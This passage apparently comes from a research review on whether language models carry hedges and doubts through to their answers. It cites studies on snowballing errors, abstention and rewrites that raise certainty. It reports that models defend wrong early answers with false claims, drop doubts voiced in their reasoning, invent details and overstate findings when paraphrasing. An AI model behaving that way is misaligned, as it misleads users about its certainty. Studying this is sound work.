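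In all four sets, GPT-3 also spread its probability more evenly over the possible next words after a weakening marker than after a strengthening one, which is closer to what a hedge is supposed to do. But the marker came before the answer, so it could change which answer the model gave. In the server example, this would be like giving the model "The crash was possibly caused by" and letting it name the cause. If it named the leak after one marker and the disk after another, we couldn't compare how it later treated the same claim.

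### Early errors that the model goes on to defend

Evidence that models stay consistent with their earlier text is easier to find. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. More than 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No", before doing any working. The answer was often wrong, and the models then justified it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and said it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

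In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same model about each false claim alone, for example whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing, because an early error leads to others that the model could have avoided. Asking the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its working contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

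Current models would answer these questions easily, but the study is relevant because the answers began with a plain "No" and the justification that followed matched it. The study didn't test answers that began with "Probably not", so we can't tell whether a hedged start would have made the model more likely to reverse. The design also leaves some doubt about whether the opening "No" caused the mistake in the justification. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding a factor from scratch, so a model might recognise its mistake later even if the "No" hadn't caused it.

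Tsui avoids this difficulty by placing an identical error in two positions, once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own reply. Any difference then comes from the position and not from what the model knows. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user had made the error and 28% when the error was in its own reply, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 0.65. The blind spot averaged 0.645 across 14 open models that don't reason before answering and was 0.414 for Claude Sonnet 4.

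Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, and "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that expressing doubt within a model's own answer changes what follows. But "Wait" comes after a claim and usually introduces a correction, while a hedge like "possibly" is part of the claim and doesn't signal that a correction will follow. The tests also added "Wait" only after errors, so they don't measure how often it would lead a model to abandon a correct statement.

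Tsui found the large blind spot using inserted errors. When models made their own errors and left them uncorrected, they caught only 4% to 11% of those errors when shown them in a user's message. The models may have been unable to recognise many of the rest wherever they appeared. Staying consistent with its own earlier text may therefore explain a smaller share of a model's ordinary mistakes than the results for inserted errors suggest.

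### Does an early guess harden as the text gets longer?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory of how a tentative guess could become a firm conclusion, which they call hypothesis lock-in. In their account, a model first samples a hypothesis, then writes reasoning conditioned on it, and then reports a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports the hypothesis. Each new sentence is more likely to support the hypothesis than to contradict it, so confidence rises as the reasoning gets longer. Accuracy doesn't rise, because the model settled on the hypothesis, right or wrong, at the first step.

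A coherent reasoner's confidence shouldn't rise on average without new evidence, so lock-in would be a clear fault. But the theory assumes that later text favours the first hypothesis and that consistency raises confidence, which is most of its conclusion. It also has no term for how tentatively the model stated the hypothesis, so "possibly the leak" and "certainly the leak" would lock in equally unless the wording changes how strongly later sentences favour the leak. A hedge swap would measure whether the wording has that effect.

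The data give the theory little support. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions with reasoning limits of about 0, 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. They predicted that calibration error would fall and then rise as reasoning got longer. Instead it fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 over the three conditions with reasoning. Across this model and a larger one, only 574 of 1,368 responses could be scored. The reported numbers also conflict. The paper reports that the small model's average confidence was more than 25 points above its accuracy in every condition, but under the paper's own definitions the calibration error can't be smaller than that gap.

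A related effect has better evidence in models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured these models' confidence as the probability they gave to the tokens of their final answer, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually raised confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length didn't cause the increase. Confidence was higher the more times the answer had already appeared in the reasoning, even among wrong answers.

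Welch and colleagues then replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a blank and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. For one model, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the mentions raised it to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Since the final answers were the same each time, the repeated mentions must have caused much of the drop in the score.

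The worry with hedges is that when a model writes "possibly the leak", "perhaps the leak" and "it might be the leak", each mention might make "the leak" a more probable continuation despite the hedge. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment would be easy to adapt by removing only the hedges and keeping the mentions.

The researchers found no systematic inflation when they instead measured confidence by asking the models whether their answers were correct, or by counting how often repeated answers agreed. For the server answer, token probabilities taken at the end might rise only because the model has become more likely to repeat the word "leak", even if it is no more confident that there is one. Agreement between repeated answers looks safer, provided that the model writes each one from the beginning.

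### When a choice settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's choice of move as it reasoned. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid drawn in text. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four moves. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

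The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated the choice explicitly, the preference had almost always settled first, typically about 520 tokens earlier. A hedge in the second half of such reasoning might therefore describe a choice that had already settled. But the researchers defined the settling point in hindsight, as the last time the preference changed, so it doesn't show that the preference could no longer change.

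Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to partly finished reasoning, stating that the model's second choice was correct. The sentence switched the model's preference every time when the move it would eventually make had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the sentence mattered, not just the interruption.

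The added sentence made an unhedged claim about a different move. A test of hedges could add "possibly" to that sentence and compare how often each version changes the model's choice. If both versions changed it equally often, the model would be responding to the suggestion and ignoring how certain it was. This test would still cover only reasoning about moves, and hedges could have a different effect in advice to an engineer.

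### Inherited errors and long answers

In an ordinary long answer, it is hard to tell whether later statements are worse because of earlier mistakes or just because the answer is long. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SALT to separate these two causes. Its tasks, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of code, each have a long answer with only one correct version, so a program can mark every item without a human or a model as judge.

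Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, items early in an answer were correct more often than later ones. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. Hard questions could explain this by producing errors throughout an answer, so Amit and colleagues edited the answers to test the effect of earlier errors. They used a task in which each letter of a DNA sequence has a fixed partner (A with T, C with G), so a mistake on one letter is no reason to make a mistake on the next. They made some correct letters wrong or corrected some wrong ones, then had the model write a later letter again.

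Corrupting earlier letters lowered the accuracy of the later letter more than repairing them raised it. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered roughly twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length had a separate, large effect, lowering accuracy by an estimated 0.43 after allowing for earlier errors. But 95% of that fall had occurred by about the 67th letter, so length can't explain why an answer keeps getting worse long after that. The estimate for length is less certain because the researchers adjusted for length statistically instead of changing it directly.

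The DNA result suggests that models imitate the text before them, even when its errors have no logical bearing on the next item. If the same is true of certainty, opening with many unhedged statements might lead to more unhedged statements about unrelated claims. A hedge could likewise make the model more cautious about unrelated claims, so a hedge-swap study would need to move the hedge to another claim.

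SALT takes its confidence scores mainly from token probabilities, not from hedging words, which don't appear in outputs such as matrices and DNA sequences. The main results report accuracy by position but compare calibration only between single items and whole lines, where it was fairly stable, so they don't show whether calibration gets worse as an answer goes on. The calibration scores use the best of several ways of rescaling the raw probabilities, so they probably make the raw values look better calibrated than they are.

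The probabilities were a poor guide to which items in an answer were wrong. For many models, a correct item had a higher probability than an incorrect one in the same answer between 45% and 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If this also holds for prose, a model that based its hedges on token probabilities would often attach "possibly" to a correct claim instead of an incorrect one.

### Did the model settle on its answer before the hedge?

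Anthropic's rhyming experiment raised the possibility that a model's conclusion is set before the model writes a hedge. If so, writing "possibly" would not change the conclusion.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked for such early decisions in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They asked it simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required it to give its verdict only on the last of five lines. At each token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. On average, the preference for the eventual answer became strong and stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable.

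That lead looks smaller given how short the answers were. In the basic version, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens, so the preference settled at around the 26th, when the model had already written more than half of the text. The earlier lines may have helped to produce the answer. When the task was to compare two sums, the preference settled after only about five tokens. The model can therefore settle on an answer before writing most of the visible working, but how early it does so depends on the question.

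Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives an example with an actual hedge. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there. Depending on the instructions, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled answers, and long reasoning barely helped. In one case, the reasoning included "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." but did not go on to establish where the car was, and the final answer was to walk.

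Here the model attached a "maybe" to the fact that decided the question, and it seems to have changed nothing. But this is a single example, and we don't know what the model would have written without the "maybe". Jo also used a second model to read the first model's activations just before it gave its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 cases (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated text. It was also "walk" for five of the six answers that ended with "drive". If the readings are right, the model did prefer walking at that point but could still change its answer, though the sample is too small to conclude more than that.

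Some wrong answers seem to depend on the choice of a single token. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, tokens that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In one case, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and openings such as "Saint" and "St" had a combined probability of about 0.50. The model wrote "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which was the most probable single token at 0.31.

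The upper figure overstates how often the model nearly got the answer right. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The token "Adam" could have led to either name. Only 3% to 10% of wrong answers were like the cathedral case, where the model gave the correct answer substantial probability but wrote a first token that didn't match it. Still, these cases suggest that a model can give substantial probability to more than one answer even when it states one plainly, and a hedge would have been a reasonable way to express that uncertainty.

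A sentence can also look important without affecting the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in single steps of a model's mathematical reasoning, both with the earlier steps intact and with those altered too, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. For Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, about 35% of steps had almost no effect. Some steps in which models appeared to check their own work also had almost no effect, so counting the hedges in a model's reasoning wouldn't show how many affected the answer. But the study changed quantities, not expressions of certainty, and a step that has no effect on the solution to an equation could still affect how confidently the model states it.

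The same distinction limits most of the evidence for the by-product view, because that evidence concerns which answer a model gives, while a hedge is about how certain the answer sounds. A model could settle on the leak before writing anything, and its later choice between "if" and "since" could still depend on whether it had written "possibly". Hedges also may not simply reflect the model's uncertainty. The models Sadi and colleagues tested left most of their wrong answers unhedged. When a question lacked a key detail and a model answered anyway, it first mentioned the gap or stated its assumption only 5.7% of the time.

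The by-product view and the causal view could both be partly right, and a hedge swap could measure how much each contributes. Suppose that in a model's ordinary answers, 70% of endings treat the leak as settled after a plain opening and 30% do after "possibly". If a researcher then assigns the openings at random and finds 55% and 45%, the wording would account for 10 of the 40 points, and whatever made the model hedge would account for the other 30. The wording probably has some effect, since swapping "that" for "who" can change an answer, but no existing result gives a good estimate of its size.

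## Do doubts in a model's reasoning reach its answer?

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and users often see only the answer. Suppose the trace about the crashed server includes "maybe the image library leaks, but a full disk would look the same in this log", and the answer reads "A memory leak caused the crash. Upgrade the library." A search for dropped hedges within the answer would find nothing, because the model hedged the claim only in its reasoning. The engineer would not learn that a full disk could also have caused the crash.

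The step from reasoning trace to answer is a natural place to look for lost doubts, because the model writes both in one run and has the whole trace as part of its input when it writes the answer. Unless it uses a tool along the way, it receives no outside evidence that could explain a change in certainty.

Most doubts in a reasoning trace shouldn't reach the answer, only those still open at the end of the trace. If the model writes "maybe the leak", then works through the log and rules out the disk, it is justified in naming the leak without a hedge. It is hard to tell which doubts are still open, because a phrase like "let me check" doesn't guarantee a real check. Zhao and colleagues found that some apparent checks had almost no effect on the answer.

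No published study seems to follow individual claims from trace to answer in this way, but several have measured parts of the process.

### Hedges in reasoning as a sign of error

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested whether hedges in reasoning predict wrong answers. They count the hedges in a trace, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and the checking phrases, such as "let me check" and "verify". The hedge-to-verify ratio is then

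ratio = hedges ÷ (checking phrases + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, and one with no hedges scores 0. The idea is that a hedge followed by a check is less worrying than one left open. Models phrase doubt differently, so the researchers built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces.

The researchers tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering graduate-level science, academic subjects and assorted reasoning puzzles. The reasoning contained no hedges in only 25.4% of the 5,455 cases, and in those cases the answer was right 96.1% of the time (1,330 of 1,384). The researchers reread the 54 wrong answers and attributed eight to the models and the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. Counting those other 46 as correct would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, but the researchers appear to have reviewed only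 the answers marked wrong, so their correction could only raise the figure.

The models were right about 80% of the time overall, which implies roughly 75% for answers that followed at least one hedge. A hedge in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence of an error, while reasoning with no hedges is strong evidence that the answer is right. The lack of a hedge in the answer itself is less reassuring, since Sadi and colleagues found that 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. The two studies used different models and questions, but length probably explains part of the difference. A model has many chances to hedge in a long trace, so the absence of hedges there is informative, whereas a short answer usually has no hedge anyway.

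Hedges in a trace may partly reflect how hard the question is. An easy question leads to a short, confident trace and a right answer, even if the model's hedges have little to do with its doubts about particular claims. Comparing traces that reach right and wrong answers to the same question would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of those doubts.

Other work supports a link between uncertainty in a model's reasoning and whether its answer is right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect mathematical explanations than in correct ones. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's token probabilities through the reasoning trace rather than the wording. For five small models, the pattern of these probabilities predicted whether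 the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. In the best case, the first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.80.

None of this shows that the doubt reaches the answer, but SELFDOUBT tests this indirectly. It also had each model state its confidence in the answer as a percentage. The average AUROC was 0.745 for the percentage alone, 0.751 for the hedge-to-verify ratio alone, and 0.790 for the two combined. Adding the ratio improved on the percentage, so the percentage the user would see was missing at least some of the information in the reasoning.

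### Summaries of the reasoning

Some providers show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace itself. Pandey and colleagues had only summaries for three of their seven models.

| Model | Text available | Share with no hedges | Accuracy when there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
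| GPT OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% (4 of 7) |

Of the summaries, 35.4% had no hedges, compared with 17.7% of the full traces. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to compression. If they are right, a user who reads a summary can miss doubts that the model expressed in its full reasoning. But the summaries and full traces came from different models. Claude and Grok may just hedge less, or the questions may be easier for them. Among the four models with full traces, the share without hedges ranged from 4.3% to 30.2%, and Gemini's summaries almost always contained a hedge.

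Claude's and Grok's hedge-free summaries rarely came with wrong answers, which suggests that the summaries did not often remove doubts that were still open. The ratio was slightly less informative in summaries than in full traces, with an AUROC of 0.729 against 0.767, which is compatible with a small loss. A provider could settle the question by comparing the number of hedges in its raw traces with the number in their summaries.

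### Do hedges in the reasoning match the model's confidence?

A doubt in the reasoning trace is only worth passing on to the answer if it reflects real uncertainty. Gani and colleagues tested whether such doubts do in seven models, using roughly 750 to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered olympiad mathematics, graduate-level questions, expert questions, legal reasoning and multi-step puzzles. A judge model scored how certain each reasoning step sounded, and the researchers compared these scores with three measures of intrinsic confidence.

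The first method uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each point in the step. The second combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states and keeps a running average, so an uncertain early step still lowers the scores of later ones. The third uses repeated sampling, which is hard to apply to a trace. If the model starts the server question again, for example, its new trace may begin with the disk, and then no step in it will correspond to the fifth step of the old trace.

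Gani and colleagues therefore keep the question and every step before the one they want to score, and have the model continue from there ten times. The confidence in a step is the share of continuations that a judge finds consistent with it:

confidence in step i = consistent continuations ÷ 10, with steps 1 to i − 1 held fixed

They call this prefix-conditioned sampling. To limit the cost, they score at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last.

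The method measures confidence in a step given everything the model has already written. Suppose the model wrongly rules out the disk in the second step. All ten continuations may then give the leak as the cause, so the third step scores 1, although half of a set of fresh traces might have given the disk. The method is therefore useful for judging the wording of a single step but a poor guide to how sure the model is of its conclusion. Asking the whole question again is a better way to measure that.

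The three measures gave quite different results on the same traces. Across steps, the rank correlation between how certain the wording sounded and the model's confidence was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for the hidden-state measure and 0.16 for repeated sampling. Token probabilities probably correlate most strongly because they depend on the wording itself. Faithfulness scores, which compare the levels of certainty and confidence, were also highest with token probabilities, but those levels are partly arbitrary. The researchers divide the raw measure by 8 and cap the result to get a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.7 on this scale needn't mean 70% sure.

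Gani and colleagues also compared two small models with versions of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On the graduate-level questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average expressed certainty fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training. Its confidence fell much less when measured from token probabilities (0.91 to 0.82) and hardly changed when measured from hidden states (0.91 to 0.93). For Llama-3.1-8B, expressed certainty fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both measures of confidence rose slightly.

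So the training made these models sound much less sure without a matching fall in confidence. They may have copied DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style, and models that learned to reason by trial and error might differ. But if many hedges in a trace are a matter of style, leaving them out of the answer doesn't necessarily hide a doubt. This fits the SELFDOUBT result, where answers after hedged reasoning were still right about three-quarters of the time.

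Wording close to the answer wasn't reliably more faithful to the model's confidence either. As a trace went on, DeepSeek-R1-8B's expressed certainty moved slightly away from its confidence, while QwQ-32B's moved slightly closer. Prompts asking the models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference on average. The study scored only the reasoning, so its results don't show how much of the expressed doubt reached the final answers.

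### Doubts that the answer leaves out

Questions with no answer give a cleaner test, because reasoning can't properly resolve the doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include such questions. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. A good response is to abstain, which means pointing out the missing weight, expressing uncertainty or declining to give a figure.

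Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, and often made up missing details. A judge that read the reasoning traces as well as the answers found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. With more room to reason, one of the models got more answerable questions right but didn't abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

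The traces also led the judge to report uncertainty about answerable questions. This was most common for s1, a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so some of the doubt in the traces was probably habit, as in Gani and colleagues' models. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a related gap, in which reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem could be solved but left it out of their answers.

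Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, directly counted doubts that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, though for models that answer questions about videos. They generated pairs of videos of simulated physical scenes, such as a ball rolling towards a seesaw. One video shows the outcome, and in the other a wall hides it or the video stops too early. They also asked nonsensical questions, such as what a colour weighs. They then took about 100 definite answers to unanswerable questions from each model. For the models with reasoning traces, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the trace expressed such a doubt.

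It found such a doubt in 17% to 24% of these cases, most often for Qwen3-VL Think. Two of the researchers labelled 100 cases without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 92% of the labels for doubt and with the judge on 89%, so the counts are reasonably reliable.

Qwen3-VL Think dropped roughly 37% or more of the doubts it voiced on unanswerable questions. It abstained on about 29% of these questions and failed on the other 71%. In 24% of the failures it voiced a doubt and then dropped it, which amounts to roughly 17% of all the unanswerable questions (0.71 × 0.24). If it also voiced a doubt every time it abstained, it dropped 17 of every 46 doubts, or 37%. If it sometimes abstained without voicing a doubt, the share was higher. The estimate is rough because the 71% and the 24% weight the types of question differently.

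In the other 76% of Qwen's failures, the judge found no suppressed doubt, so most of the false certainty was already in the reasoning. Across the six models studied, 87% to 99% of failures included an invented observation, such as a bounce that the video doesn't show. When the reasoning reports the bounce as fact, it contains no doubt about it for the answer to leave out.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 4 to 13 percentage points more often with reasoning than without, but Qwen3-VL Think abstained less often than the version that doesn't reason. On one set of nonsensical questions, Qwen3-VL Think abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the other version. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training that rewards definite answers without penalising speculation may explain why some models answer despite doubts in their reasoning, but they didn't test this.

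When instructed to write "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-VL Think abstained on 74% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% under the ordinary prompt. It also wrongly abstained on 5.5% of the answerable ones, up from 1.4%. The model could evidently detect insufficient evidence in many of the cases where it had answered anyway under the ordinary prompt.

### What reasoning does to the answer's probabilities

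When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer may not reveal a doubt that the wording leaves out. A common measure of this doubt is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B whether certain objects appeared in photographs. The entropy of the answer separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.899 for the version that answers directly, but only 0.492, no better than guessing, for the version that reasons first.

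This is probably because the trace already has a conclusion by then. Once it contains "so there is a chair", the model will almost certainly answer "yes", whether or not there is a chair. Welch and colleagues saw a similar effect from repeated mentions of an answer.

The entropy of the reasoning itself still contained some information, with an AUROC of 0.647, but less than the entropy of the direct answers. For another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B, answer entropy still had an AUROC of 0.716. The Qwen comparison is also imperfect because the reasoning version gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, and leaving these out may have removed the cases where it was least sure. Its score also depends on only 34 false "yes" answers. On a harder set of visual questions, the answer entropy of Qwen's reasoning version still had an AUROC of 0.66.

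Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, studied which phrases in a reasoning trace are associated with a high or low probability for the final answer, using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. In the paper's table, "perhaps" is associated with a lower probability in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the text contradicts this by listing it with higher confidence in both. In Phi-4, "maybe" was associated with a lower probability. Some of the doubt in these traces therefore seems to affect the answer's probability, though the pattern varied between models and all nine remained overconfident.

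The researchers also tried to show that the phrases cause the confidence by telling models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. This reduced the distilled Qwen model's expected calibration error from 0.334 to 0.318, but telling it to use those phrases reduced the error even more, to 0.312. The improvement may therefore have come from the extra instructions or from answering again. The distilled Llama model's calibration error fell much more when it was told to avoid the phrases, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 25%.

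### Why stated confidence can still improve

Several studies from 2025 seem to show the opposite, that reasoning helps models report their confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on six datasets. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

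Better accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement in calibration. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning model built on it were right about equally often (72% and 73%), but the expected calibration error was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The ordinary model gave one of two high confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider range, although its confidence was rarely below 55%. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the parts of the reasoning in which models considered alternatives or went back over earlier steps.

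Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a similar benefit in DeepSeek-R1-32B. They controlled how long it reasoned about 270 questions before it gave an answer and a percentage confidence. The percentage separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 after a few hundred tokens of it. A different model, which saw only the trace, estimated confidence about as well as DeepSeek did (0.84 and 0.85 for long traces), so a reader can recover much of the doubt from the trace.

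Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no confidence to report until it has written out the alternatives, which seems too strong. The study that applied a linear predictor to a model's activations found that they contained a good deal of information about reliability, even when nobody had asked about confidence. The two sets of estimates for DeepSeek's answers also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the percentage wasn't just a summary of the visible text.

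These improvements are compatible with answers that leave out doubts, mainly because the prompts asked the models to state their confidence. Yoon and colleagues told the models to assess their confidence before stating it, and had to force several of them to do so because they rarely did it on their own. The ordinary prompts in AbstentionBench and TRAPSBench didn't ask for confidence. A model may therefore omit a doubt that it could report if asked.

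The answer's entropy can become less informative while the model's stated confidence improves. Suppose the trace about the server considers the leak and the disk, then settles on the leak as the better explanation. After "the cause was a memory", the next token is almost certainly "leak", so the entropy is close to zero. If the prompt also asks for a percentage, the model can still write "60%" from the same trace, because both explanations are in its input. If the prompt doesn't ask, the model may just write "A memory leak caused the crash".

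Some of the disagreement between studies remains unexplained. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also asked reasoning models for a confidence percentage, and found that it was often above 85% even for wrong answers. The models became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. Part of the disagreement may be because Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Podolak and Verma also used AUROC, which measures only how well the percentages rank right answers above wrong ones, and can improve while all the percentages are too high. But Yoon and colleagues found that calibration itself improved as the reasoning went on. Their study used different models and questions from Mei and colleagues' study, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

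Mei and colleagues also gave the trace to a model in a second run and asked it to look for flaws before stating a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So for some models, rereading the reasoning can recover doubts that the first answer didn't convey, but a provider would need to test each model before relying on this.

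## What happens to hedges when a model rewrites or summarises text?

Suppose the engineer asks a model to turn an incident note into one sentence for customers. The note reads "A memory leak in the image library possibly caused the crash", and the model writes "A memory leak caused last night's outage." Rewriting is easier to study than reasoning because a researcher can compare the two texts, and the model receives no new evidence that would justify more certainty than the note expressed.

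### How often a rewrite changes the certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half chosen for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and put the X-ray sentences into plainer language. A judge model compared each rewrite with its source without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of rewrites that sounded either more or less certain than the source.

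| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

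Changing one or two words is often enough to make a claim sound more certain. When paraphrasing a finding that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time, Gemini changed "may be" to "is". In a news rewrite about regrowing tissue after amputation, Claude replaced "provide evidence that" with "Scientists have discovered that". GPT-5.4-nano kept the original phrase, which is consistent with its lower rates of such changes.

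The instructions may explain part of the gap between findings and X-ray sentences. The prompt for paraphrasing findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which encourages models to replace words like "may" that they might otherwise have kept. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the plain-language prompt required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Belem and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a model's training text probably contains confident versions of many general scientific claims but nothing about a particular patient's lungs.

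The lowest rates are close to what the judge's errors alone could produce. An early version of the judge wrongly reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs of equally certain texts, so GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5% may not reflect any real change. Errors at that rate can't explain a result of 75%. An older classifier, trained on human ratings, found changes in 29% to 42% of the five models' news rewrites. Such classifiers miss many increases in certainty, so these lower figures don't show that the judge overcounted.

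### More certain or less certain?

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on findings. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often.

The judge's errors could create some of this imbalance, because 9 of its 13 false alarms were rises. We can roughly correct for this by subtracting 9 percentage points from a model's rises and 4 from its falls. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in 50% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 25%, which leaves about two rises per fall after the correction. Gemini raised certainty in 15% of paraphrased X-ray sentences and lowered it in 10%, and the correction makes these rates nearly equal. The older classifier also found more rises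 than falls in the news rewrites of all five models, so the imbalance in news rewrites probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

Larger models from the same companies didn't consistently do better. On news rewriting, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 75% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano. It raised certainty in 15% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, so it understated findings about twice as often as it overstated them. The direction can differ by task. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in 3%. None of these models is among the newest, and newer ones may behave differently.

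### What repeated paraphrasing does

People often put a text through a model more than once, asking for a shorter version and then a friendlier one. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase its own output, for a total of five passes. The judge compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass, and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the source kept rising with further passes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

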